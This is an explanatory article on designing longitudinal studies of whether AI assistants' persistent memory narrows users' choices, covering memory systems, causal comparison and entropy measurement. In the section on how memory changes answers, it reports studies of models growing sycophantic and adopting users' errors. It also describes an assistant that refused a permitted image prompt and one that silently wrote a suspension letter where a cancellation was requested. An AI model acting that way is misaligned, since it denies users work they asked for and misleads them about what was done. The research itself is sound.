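# Longitudinal Study Designs for Detecting Whether AI Assistants Narrow Their Users' Behavior

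## What assistant memory is and what a study of narrowing must compare

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them for cooking, shopping, travel, work and personal advice. Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant stores in one conversation and uses in later ones. Companies offer it as a convenience, so that a user who has mentioned a nut allergy once doesn't have to mention it again. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the memories stored in real ChatGPT accounts, warns that an assistant that keeps fitting its answers to a user's stated beliefs may gradually confine that user in a "conversational filter bubble". Finding out whether this happens takes a longitudinal study, which follows people over months or years. The design of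 such a study depends on what the memory feature does to a conversation.

### How memory reaches the next conversation

The language model that writes an assistant's replies keeps no record of earlier conversations. It computes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time, and a new conversation starts with none of the user's earlier messages in that window. *CALMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for chat applications, points out that even a window of two million tokens (words or pieces of words) contains nothing from yesterday's session.

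So developers store the information outside the model and paste it back in. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this external memory from internal memory, which resides in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in its temporary internal states. Consumer assistants' memory features are mostly external. This helps experimenters because a company can give external memory to one user and withhold it from another while both talk to the same model.

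*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, breaks the cycle into steps. When a session opens, the software fetches the user's profile and summaries of recent sessions. It then inserts them into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's first message. When the session ends, the software summarizes it and updates the profile. In symbols,

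U(t+1) = Update( U(t), (u(t), a(t), feedback(t)) ),

where U(t) is the stored profile, u(t) the user's message and a(t) the assistant's answer. The answer is one of the inputs, so something the assistant proposed can end up in the profile alongside what the user volunteered.

Assistants store different kinds of memory, the simplest being a list of saved facts. The software developer Willison (2024) found that ChatGPT's first memory feature used a tool named "bio", and whatever the model wrote to it reappeared in the model's input in future conversations. Users can dictate such facts, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", but mostly they do not. Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and checked the message before each entry for an explicit request, such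 as "remember" or "note that". They found one for 84 entries, about 4 percent. The trigger words they name are English, and 48 of the 80 volunteers lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the true share may be somewhat higher, though it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the entries.

A second form is a running profile, which software writes in the background from past chats. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming", and its *Dreaming* presents it as a remedy for saved facts that go stale. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got ChatGPT to print his profile. It covered his programming languages, his home town and his experiments with prickly pear syrup, and it described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". The profile had already affected an earlier request, when he asked for a picture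 of a dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added an unrequested sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives.

These profiles are much shorter than the conversations they summarize. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk based on a year of reverse engineering, Khemani (2026) said that his own ChatGPT profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, all of which entered every new conversation. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) studied a different system, which reduces conversations to separate facts, and reported that an average of 101,601 tokens of conversation became 2,909 tokens of retrieved memory, a ratio of about 35 to 1. Qualifications are easy to lose in that much compression. Khemani had once asked ChatGPT to help him choose between holidays in Thailand and Turkey. He went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey, but his profile said he had visited both. A profile could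 similarly record that a user likes a dish the user had only considered.

The remaining form is search on demand. According to Willison, in 2025 ChatGPT included details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one, while Claude called a search tool when it needed history, and the user could watch it do so. The products have since become more alike. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics while the user chats, and paying users can also have it search old conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and says remembered details may also affect how ChatGPT words a web search. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) uses the term "context packing" for selecting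 the relevant pieces of a user's emails, photos and other data, because the full set is far too large for the context window.

A recommender system, such as the one behind a video site's front page, ranks items from an existing catalogue. An assistant instead writes a new answer to a request the user makes in their own words, and it can change which options come up at all and how it argues for them.

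OpenAI has published two ChatGPT answers, one without memory and one with it, to a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposed the waterfront, Chinatown, Little India, the hawker centres (open-air food halls) and a last day of either gardens or beach. When it remembered that the user photographed wildlife and liked quiet dinners, it proposed the bird park and the night safari, neither of which was in the first answer. It advised against the beach resort and a packed day of the famous districts, and ranked the hawker centres last because the user disliked cramped seating. Memory therefore removed some options and added others. OpenAI chose the pair to advertise the feature, and a single pair can't show which effect would be larger over a year of requests.

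### Narrowing, and the comparison it calls for

Narrowing means that the range of one person's choices shrinks over time, while homogenization means that different people's choices become more alike. Suppose a user, Ana, asks an assistant for dinner ideas all year. If her dinners come from eight cuisines in January but mostly from Thai and Italian cooking in December, her range has narrowed. If she and her neighbours all drift towards the same twenty dishes, their cooking has homogenized, even if each still eats a varied diet.

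Both definitions concern what people choose, and an assistant's answers are only one influence on those choices. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Suggesting Thai food makes the answer narrower. Whether the user's lunches become narrower depends on what the user does with the suggestion and what they would have eaten without it.

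Requests can also be misleading evidence of narrowing. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its test of assistant memory around the observation that users rarely restate personal constraints when they ask for something. If her assistant has memory, Ana might type "dinner tonight?" instead of "a vegetarian dinner without nuts, not pasta again". The variety of words in her requests would drop sharply even though her cooking hadn't changed.

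Suppose a researcher avoids these mistakes and measures Ana's dinners directly, as an effective number of options. This is the number of equally used categories that would give the same spread as her actual, uneven choices. Her effective number is 8 in January, when her assistant gets memory, and 6 in December. Memory may not have caused the whole drop, because during the year she may also have had a child, taken a job with longer hours, or learned which recipes she likes. If she would have ended the year at 6.5 without memory, then memory accounts for only half an option of the two-option drop.

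The effect of memory on Ana is therefore Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her range in December with memory and Y(0) is the counterfactual, her range in the same December without it. Here the effect is 6 − 6.5 = −0.5. The before-and-after comparison uses her January range of 8 as Y(0), which is correct only if nothing else would have changed her range in eleven months. The observed fall from 8 to 6 is consistent with very different values of Y(0).

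| Ana's range in December had she had no memory feature | Effect of memory on her range |
|---|---|
| 8 | −2 |
| 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 |

In the bottom row, Ana's range of dinners narrowed over the year, but it would have narrowed more without memory. A researcher cannot tell which row is hers from more careful records of her dinners, because she lived through December only once, with memory on.

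Other people have to stand in for the missing Ana, and the obvious candidates are users who have switched memory off, but they are an unusual group. Memory is on by default for individual Claude accounts, for instance, so the people without it are mostly those who chose to turn it off in the settings. In a hypothetical group of 200 users, memory has no effect on anyone. Half of them are pressed for time and have a range of 5, and the other half have a range of 8. People in a hurry seldom open the settings, so 80 of the 100 hurried users still have memory on, compared with 50 of the 100 others. The average range is then about 6.2 among users with memory and 7.1 among users without it, a gap of about one option even though memory has no effect. Lack of time is a confounder, meaning something that affects both exposure to memory and range of choice, and so can look like an effect of memory.

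A researcher who knows which users are in a hurry can compare hurried users who have memory with hurried users who don't, but can't do the same for confounders nobody recorded. Random assignment deals with both kinds. If software decides at random who gets memory, the two groups will be similar on average in hurry, age and every other personal characteristic. The group without memory is the control group, and its average in December estimates what the memory group's average would have been without memory. If both groups start at 8, and the memory group ends at 6 and the control group at 6.5, the estimated effect of memory is −0.5. The effects of new babies and new jobs cancel out because they are similar on average in both groups.

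These differences between people cancel only approximately, and they cancel better in larger groups. If individual ranges typically differ from the average by about 2 options (a standard deviation of 2), chance alone would typically separate the averages of two 20-person groups by about 0.6, more than the half-option effect. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would typically separate them by about 0.09, so a half-option effect would be easy to detect. The comparison still measures only the average effect. If memory narrowed half the users' ranges by one option and widened the other half's by one, the two groups' averages would be about the same.

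With random assignment, a study could in principle measure people only once, at the end. Measuring the same people repeatedly allows each person to be compared with their own starting point, so lasting differences between adventurous and unadventurous eaters don't add noise. It also shows how the effect changes over time. Khemani describes memory as a loop in which the profile shapes conversations and the conversations then revise the profile. If such a loop drives narrowing, the gap between the groups should tend to grow over the months. A gap that opened in the first week and then stayed the same size would look more like a one-time change in the answers.

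A study also needs to define "with memory" and "without memory", because the products allow several versions of each. A ChatGPT user who turns memory off keeps the old chats, and the software may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Claude has one setting that pauses memory but keeps what is stored, and another that deletes it. A control user who has written "I am vegetarian" in the custom instructions brings that fact into every conversation, even with memory off.

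Switching memory on does not guarantee that an assistant will remember much. Fifteen of the 80 volunteers whose data Dash and colleagues analyzed had no memory entries at all. When Qin and colleagues tested the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on tasks that involved operating other software, it scored 38 percent on the use of personal information, against 90 percent in an ideal reference condition. The feature is also changing quickly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how reliably ChatGPT follows remembered preferences, which rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026. A trial that compares users who were offered memory with users who were not estimates the effect of offering the version available at the time. A null result from 2025 would therefore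 be weak evidence about the stronger product of 2026.

Researchers can approach the missing comparison with four kinds of study. In a holdout cohort, a company withholds memory from a randomly chosen group long after everyone else has received it. Switch-off tests give all groups the same product without memory after months of different treatment, so any remaining difference lies in the users and not in the answers they are getting. Panel studies recruit people and measure them repeatedly, so researchers outside the companies can record choices people make outside the assistant, such as what they cooked. Natural experiments use a change that researchers did not assign but that separates otherwise similar users or periods, as when OpenAI released its 2026 memory update to paying users in the United States before releasing it to users elsewhere.

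## How stored memory could narrow a person's choices

Memory can narrow what Ana eats only if the software stores something about her taste, brings it into a later conversation and lets it change the suggestions there. Ana then has to follow those suggestions often enough to matter, and the software has to treat her choices as further evidence of her taste, so that its next suggestions lean the same way. If any of these steps is weak, the whole effect is weaker. Researchers have done much more testing of how memory changes the software's answers than of the steps that involve a person.

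### What the software stores

Users requested only about 4 percent of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had directly commanded 4.64 percent of the 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates in its larger sample. Stored memories therefore depend mostly on what the software infers from ordinary requests.

Most of those inferences are accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade each entry against the user's earlier messages. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. But an accurate entry can still leave out what matters for variety. When one participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which records the band the user already knew but not that they were looking for others.

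The stored entries also tend to record lasting preferences. About half described the user's state of mind. Of those, 73 percent recorded desires (preferences, wishes and goals) and 14 percent recorded emotions. An assistant that relies on stored preferences could narrow a user's choices, but some stored desires could have the opposite effect. One entry noted a user's strong desire "to make meaningful changes in his life". Dash and colleagues checked the entries against what users had typed, so their results can't show whether the stored preferences covered the full range of what those users liked.

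### What comes back in a later conversation

Some assistants put a user's whole profile into every conversation, as ChatGPT did when Khemani examined his. Others search a store and select which passages to include. A common method converts the request and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, returning the three closest passages. If Ana asks for dinner ideas, the closest passages will probably be about earlier dinners, but this method doesn't measure whether she still likes them.

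People's tastes change, and they often don't say so. *TransMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for this problem, gives the example of someone who preferred quick solo workouts and then joined a hiking group. That person may ask for exercise ideas without mentioning the group, and a search of old conversations could return the solo workouts. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) simulates conversations in which events change a user's preferences. The designers control how openly the user signals the change, and in half of the events the new preference contradicts the old one. Memory seems most likely to hold people to old choices when their preferences have changed in this way, because an assistant without memory would know neither the old preference nor the new one.

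Changes that users state outright are easier to handle, though weak models still get them wrong. In one test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user replaced one preference with another and mentioned the old one only as something in the past. Moving that mention closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, return the old preference 36.7 percent of the time, up from 14.8 percent. The more capable GPT-4o never returned it.

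Assistants can also use memories where they aren't relevant. *PersistBench* (2026) gave 18 models stored memories and requests from unrelated areas of life, and the median failure rate was 53 percent. A study that tracked only Ana's dinners could therefore miss an effect of her stored food preferences on, say, her holidays.

### How memory changes an answer

Wang and colleagues use the term "preference narrowing" for answers that leave out useful options. They combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice, and pooled the models' answers to each request into a list of about 20 options. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each persona, and human annotators agreed with it about 84 percent of the time. The score of an answer is

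useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|,

where A is the set of options useful to that person and C is the set the answer recommends. If ten options would suit Ana and the answer names four of them, recall is 40 percent. Thirteen models answered the requests with no user information, with retrieved conversations, with a written profile, and with both.

| Useful-item recall (%) | No user information | Retrieved conversations | Profile | Both |
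|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 66.4 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 85.1 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 40.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 54.4 | 37.0 | 22.1 |
| Average of all 13 models | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |

Recall fell for every model under every kind of personalization, but the size of the drop is less certain. In a separate regression on 800 scored answers, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile lowers recall by 0.055 and retrieved conversations lower it by 0.025. If both analyses use the same scale, those effects are a small fraction of the drops in the table. Some of the drop may also come from answers that discuss fewer options at greater length.

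A user may still see a wide range of options over a year even if each answer lists fewer of them. Suppose 20 dinners would suit Ana and each answer names eight. If the answers always name the same eight, she never hears of the other twelve. If each answer names eight at random, she will have seen about 18 of the 20 after five requests. Wang and colleagues sampled each answer 20 times, but they used fixed, synthetic memories, so their test can't show what happens as a real history builds up.

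In an early workshop version of *Recalling Too Well*, researchers at Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, tested how often a model's answer to a creative request matched a preference that the user had mentioned before but the request didn't call for. For example, the model might name the user's favorite dystopian novel when asked for a dystopian novel. Zep, whose memory product was among those tested, reprinted some of the results in a rebuttal, *Sycophancy is a design choice*. GPT-5.2's answers matched the preference 21 percent of the time with no context, 56 percent with the earlier conversation pasted in, 58 percent with Zep's memory, and 87 percent with Mem0, a competing product.

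Zep has a commercial stake in the dispute, but one of its objections is strong. The experimenters' prompt told the model to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories", an instruction written for tests of recall, and this probably inflated the results. A study of narrowing should compare Zep's figure with the 21 percent baseline without memory, because a user without memory who opens a new chat brings no earlier conversation into it. Zep's figure is almost three times as high as that baseline, though Zep argues that its product did about as well as the pasted conversation. Zep also suggests that recommending a favorite novel is good personalization, which isn't obvious, since the user has presumably read it.

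The later version of the study, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), tested for errors instead of using creative requests. It simulated users who held a mistaken view and checked whether a model that had answered a question correctly would switch to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2 percent when it had Mem0's extracts from it. The extracts tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Similarly, if Ana expressed a preference tentatively, the extracts could drop her hedge, and the preference could then influence later answers more than her own words would have.

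All of these experiments used artificial histories. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State University that used real ones. The researchers had 38 people talk to a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks and collected an average of 90 requests from each. They then compared five models with and without this history. Four became more agreeable with it, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. Models mirrored users' political views more only when the conversations revealed those views. The study measured agreement rather than the range of options, and it kept each person's conversations in a single context window, so most of it concerns one very long conversation rather than persistent memory.

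Random text from synthetic conversations, with nothing in it about the user, also made some of the models more agreeable. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a long memory by itself raised the share of Gemini's answers lacking important information from 16 to 40 percent. Memory may therefore change answers partly by lengthening the model's input, and that effect could grow over months of use even if the added text contained nothing new about the user's taste.

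An assistant's memory of past interactions can even override the user's current request. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) collected 118 public reports of problems with AI systems, many of them about an assistant's use of past interactions. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Because the collection includes only reported problems, it can't show how common the behavior is. In controlled tests of six models, Yang found that the models generally held on to positions formed earlier in an interaction. Some resisted the new instruction, while others changed the work they produced.

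### Whether people follow the answer

A final experiment by Yang, with 360 participants, tested what people do with such an answer. Some received a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it as instructed, and 75 percent of them sent it. Only 11 of those who sent it still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. People may accept a changed result more readily when the work is already done. They may also get little warning of the change. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) reports that models rarely mentioned a conflict between a user's preference and the correct answer when the preference was supplied the way a memory system would supply it.

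Yang's experiment concerned a single letter, whereas *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examined whole sets of choices. It compared people's choices with those of AI agents acting on their behalf, either a generic agent given no information about the person or a personalized agent given a description of them. The comparison covers distinctiveness, or how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, and the variety within one person's set.

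The first study used the Facebook profiles of 1,000 American users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed. The generic agent received only the pair, while the personalized agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

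Both agents made users less distinctive by favoring popular pages. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized agent by 0.08. But the personalized agent reduced variety more. It reduced the spread of choices across categories such as music and sport by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. It also reduced the spread in personality among the pages' followers by 0.09, while the generic agent increased it by 0.12. These effects are modest, and neither agent could introduce anything new because every option was a page the user already followed.

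In the second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogs, which listed 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Their 12,097 choices served as the human baseline. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person. The personalized agent used a 20-line summary of that person's ChatGPT history, so it is a reasonable approximation of an assistant with a stored profile.

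The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than the people's own, by 2.20 standard deviations, while the personalized agent's were more distinctive, by 0.74. The generic agent's sets were also more varied than the people's, by 0.29 both in the content of the items' descriptions and across genres. The personalized agent's sets were less varied than the people's in description content, by 0.18, but about as varied across genres. Personalization therefore reduced variety on both measures compared with the generic agent, but only in description content compared with the people's own choices.

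Matz and colleagues then had some agents pick all their items at once and others pick one at a time. They also gave some personalized agents the person's actual choices from the same catalog instead of the summary. When these agents picked one at a time, each new pick was added to the list of past choices. The table shows variety relative to a random selection from the catalog, in standard deviations, so a lower number means a less varied set.

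| Who chose | Variety across genres | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Generic agent, all at once | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Generic agent, one at a time | −1.05 | −0.59 |
| Agent with summary, all at once | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Agent with summary, one at a time | −0.49 | −0.84 |
| Agent with past choices, all at once | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| Agent with past choices, one at a time | −1.72 | −1.39 |

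Of the setups in these experiments, the one in the last row most closely resembles a memory that learns from each choice, and it has the least variety. Feedback can't fully explain this, because the generic agent had no information about anyone, and its variety across genres still fell steeply, from −0.10 to −1.05, when it picked one item at a time.

These results are limited evidence on whether memory narrows people's choices, because agents did the choosing and nobody tracked whether the participants' own later choices changed. When people chose for themselves, they saw the catalog in random order, ranked by ChatGPT for general appeal, or ranked by ChatGPT for them personally. The variety of their choices didn't differ significantly between the three orders. The only significant difference was that choices were slightly less distinctive with the personalized order than with the random one.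 But all 150 items remained available in every condition. An assistant that names five movies has more influence than a reordered catalog and less than an agent that chooses for its user, so neither kind of experiment tested ordinary advice.

How much memory narrows a person's choices depends on how many of those choices the assistant decides. A hypothetical user, Ana, rotates equally among five cuisines, so her effective number of options is 5. Memory raises the Thai share of her assistant's suggestions from 20 to 50 percent, and the other four cuisines split the rest equally. If the assistant chooses every dinner, her effective number falls to 4. If she instead asks about three dinners in ten and follows the suggestion half the time, the assistant decides 15 percent of her dinners. Thai food then makes up 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 20 = 24.5 percent of what she eats, and her effective number is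 4.97.

### How a choice gets back into memory

The effect grows if the assistant learns from those dinners. Let each extra percentage point of Thai food in Ana's diet add g points to the Thai share of the suggestions. If the assistant decides 15 percent of her dinners, the Thai share of her diet settles at

20 + 4.5 / (1 − 0.15g) percent.

With g = 1 this is 25.3 percent, and with g = 3 it is 28.2 percent, which still leaves an effective number of 4.9. So for an occasional user, the loop adds to the effect but levels off. If the assistant decided half of Ana's dinners, g = 2 would be enough for the loop to continue until every suggestion was Thai. Nobody has measured g for a real assistant, and its value depends on how the software records choices. Habits can also reinforce themselves without an assistant, for instance because Ana already has the ingredients.

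Ideally, a memory system would record who suggested a dinner. According to Zep, Mem0's standard instructions restrict it to extracting memories from the user's messages. If Ana writes that she made the Thai curry and loved it, such a system can store that she loved it but not that the assistant suggested it. Bensal and colleagues tried including the assistant's messages by relabeling them as the user's. This reduced the errors they were studying, but the resulting memories typically attributed the assistant's views to the user. A dinner the assistant suggested could therefore be stored as Ana's preference before she had cooked anything.

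Stored memories can preserve the reason for a purchase. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a test in which a user who had recently got into jasmine tea bought some as a birthday present for a sister. All ten stored memories of the purchase correctly described it as a gift, so the software could avoid counting it as further evidence of the user's own taste.

Later rewriting of stored memories can introduce new errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and found that they could drift from the original conversation. In one case the software rewrote plans as an ongoing activity. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate of later answers by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models.

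The evidence that old memories shape new ones in real accounts is weaker. Dash and colleagues measured how much the wording of ChatGPT's memories overlapped with the user's history. The average overlap rose from 70 to 84 percent when they added memories from past conversations to the comparison, but some of this rise would have happened anyway because any added text gives more words to match. A direct test would track whether a suggestion that a real user accepted is stored in memory and then reappears in a later answer, ideally in a trial that randomizes memory.

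### How memory could widen choice

An assistant without memory has no record of what it suggested yesterday. If it tends to give the same answer to "dinner tonight?", Ana may get that answer every night. Similarly, when the generic agent in the second study by Matz and colleagues picked one item at a time, its choices varied less across genres than those of the agent with a personal summary (−1.05 against −0.49), although they varied more in content. People usually ask for one dinner or one movie at a time, so the single-item results may be a better guide to everyday use than the results for whole sets.

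The experiment also gave the generic agent help that an ordinary assistant without memory wouldn't have. The software removed each chosen item from the catalog before the next pick, so no agent could choose the same movie twice. An assistant needs some record of past choices to apply that rule across conversations. With that record, it could also suggest a cuisine Ana hasn't tried, or recommend bands like Nirvana without repeating the ones it named last month.

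Personalization can also take people beyond the best-known options. The personalized agent in the second study picked less popular movies, books and podcasts than the participants picked for themselves. But it also narrowed the range of content in each person's set, so less popular choices are not necessarily more varied.

A record of past choices can widen or narrow an assistant's next suggestion, depending on how the assistant uses it. In the experiment, the agent whose picks varied least had the most complete record of earlier picks and used it to find similar options. A developer could instruct an assistant to use the same record to avoid repetition. Matz and colleagues propose, but did not test, a control that lets users set how much exploration they want.

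## Measuring the range of one person's choices over time

To test whether memory narrows Ana's choices, a researcher needs comparable measurements of her range in January and December. The usual method is to sort her choices into categories and calculate how evenly they spread across them. Carelessness in either step can make her range appear to fall when her tastes haven't changed.

### What counts as a choice

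A choice can be a topic Ana asks about, an option she picks from an answer, or something she buys or cooks afterwards. The range of each can change separately. She could ask about as many topics as ever but book the same two restaurants every time. Conversation logs contain people's requests but rarely show what they did next, so studies based on logs mostly measure topics.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. A language model labeled each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as summarizing a text or looking up a fact, and one of thirty subject areas. But "food and drink" is a single subject area, so if a user's conversations about dinner went from covering eight cuisines to two, their subject label would stay the same.

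Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, instead derived their categories from the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers. GPT-4o described the topic of each conversation, software clustered the descriptions into 99 groups, and two of the researchers merged these into 40 topics. A study of an assistant's memory needs categories fine enough to separate the choices that a stored preference could affect, which for Ana means cuisines or dishes.

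Some choices fit several categories. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, measured the variety of people's podcast listening on Spotify using 13 category tags. When a podcast had four tags, they counted each play as a quarter of a play in each category. Someone who played only that podcast would get the same score as someone who played four podcasts from four different categories. Holtz and colleagues found less variety among listeners who received personalized recommendations, but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from those listeners playing podcasts with fewer tags.

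### Choice entropy and the effective number of options

Choice entropy is the Shannon entropy of a person's shares:

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

where p(k) is the share of choices in category k. It is zero if every choice falls in one category and highest if all categories have equal shares. The exponential of H is the effective number of options, which is easier to interpret. Suppose Ana cooks 30 dinners in each of two months.

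| Cuisine | Dinners in January | Dinners in December |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 8 | 15 |
| Italian | 6 | 9 |
| Mexican | 6 | 3 |
| Indian | 4 | 3 |
| Japanese | 4 | 0 |
| Greek | 2 | 0 |
| **Choice entropy H (nats)** | **1.71** | **1.17** |
| **Effective number, exp(H)** | **5.6** | **3.2** |

For example, half of the December dinners are Thai, so Thai food contributes −0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.35 to that month's entropy. A plain count of cuisines falls from six to four, but it doesn't show that Thai and Italian food now make up four-fifths of her dinners. The effective number reflects that concentration, but it is not a count of categories that anyone could list. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, gives the same warning about its effective number of topics.

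A given change in H always corresponds to the same percentage change in the effective number. Ana's entropy fell by 0.55, so her effective number fell by 42 percent.

### Why someone who asks less looks narrower

The formula calls for the true shares behind Ana's cooking, but a researcher sees only the dinners she happened to cook. Using the observed shares gives an estimate that is too low on average, for which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) includes a proof. A small sample misses some categories altogether and contains too much of others by luck, and both make the shares look less even than they are. With K categories and N choices, the estimate falls short by about

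(K − 1) / (2N).

If a user chooses equally among ten categories, the true H is ln 10 = 2.30. With 100 choices, the shortfall is 9/200 and the expected estimate is about 2.26. With 20 choices, the shortfall is 9/40 and the expected estimate is about 2.08 (the formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives 2.04). The estimates of 2.26 and 2.08 correspond to effective numbers of 9.6 and 8.0. A user who went from 100 requests a month to 20 would seem to lose about one and a half options while choosing exactly as before. That is three times the half-option effect of memory in the earlier example of Ana's year.

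Simply counting categories makes the problem worse, because the count tends to fall when a person makes fewer choices. Twenty random choices among ten equally likely categories cover 8.8 categories on average, while ten choices cover only 6.5, a drop of 26 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson split each person's active days into quarters and counted the different purposes and subject areas in each. These counts fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent between the first quarter and the last, but some of that fall could have come from people having fewer conversations with Copilot per active day.

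The same bias can make a person's range appear to widen. Karnam and colleagues found that the entropy of their participants' topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. The participants averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or about 20 a month, across 40 possible topics. With so few conversations each month, growth in use alone could explain part of the rise, and they describe no correction for it.

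Volume of use also confounds comparisons between people with many stored memories and people with few. Heavy users give the assistant more to remember, and their larger samples make their measured range wider. Memory could then appear to widen choices even if it had no effect.

Random assignment removes this difference at the start of a study, but the feature being tested may then change how much people use the product. In the Spotify experiment, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there received either personalized recommendations or podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised the number of people who played any podcast by 36 percent. With personalization, entropy was 11.5 percent lower among people who played at least one podcast but 21.2 percent higher among all subscribers in the experiment, because anyone who played nothing had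 an entropy of zero and personalization left fewer such people.

The result for all subscribers reflects both how varied their listening was and how much they listened. The result for listeners alone compares two different kinds of people, because personalization attracted extra listeners. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found a fall of 0.07. That estimate is the most useful of the three for a study of narrowing, though it assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between listeners.

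Controlling for the number of requests in a regression has the same flaw if memory changes that number. The regression compares people who made equally many requests, but they may be different sorts of people in the two groups. It is safer to reduce the bias within each person's score and report the number of requests as a separate outcome. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, reports users' total rounds of chat alongside the entropy of their intents, so readers can check whether both changed.

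### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds the expected shortfall to the estimate. It requires the number of categories, which a researcher may not know, since Ana may like cuisines she didn't cook that month. The version in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) uses the number of categories that appear in the sample. In the ten-category example with 20 choices, this raises the average estimate from 2.04 to 2.24, removing about three-quarters of the bias.

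The correction becomes unreliable when there are few choices per category. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof that if the number of choices grows only in proportion to the number of categories, the worst-case error never shrinks to zero, with or without the correction. Splitting 10 cuisines into 200 dishes therefore requires far more data. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, the correction was so large for sparse data that it produced negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. More elaborate corrections also produced wrong values, though these looked plausible.

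Another approach adds a small imaginary count to every category before calculating the shares. This can reverse the bias, making users who asked less look much more adventurous. Suppose there are ten cuisines, a user eats only Thai food, and the researcher adds one imaginary dinner per cuisine. The effective number of cuisines is 1.6 with 100 real dinners, but 7.3 with five.

The choice of estimator can change a published finding considerably. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives people use with it. The measured association in Italian fell from 20.0 to 11.4 percent when they used the estimator that had performed best in their tests. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested, so the original conclusion mostly held, though the association was about half as large.

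A researcher can also draw equal numbers of choices from each period. If Ana made 100 choices in January and 20 in December, the researcher takes 20 at random from January, calculates the entropy, and averages the result over many draws. Both months' estimates are still too low, but by similar amounts, so most of the bias cancels in the comparison.

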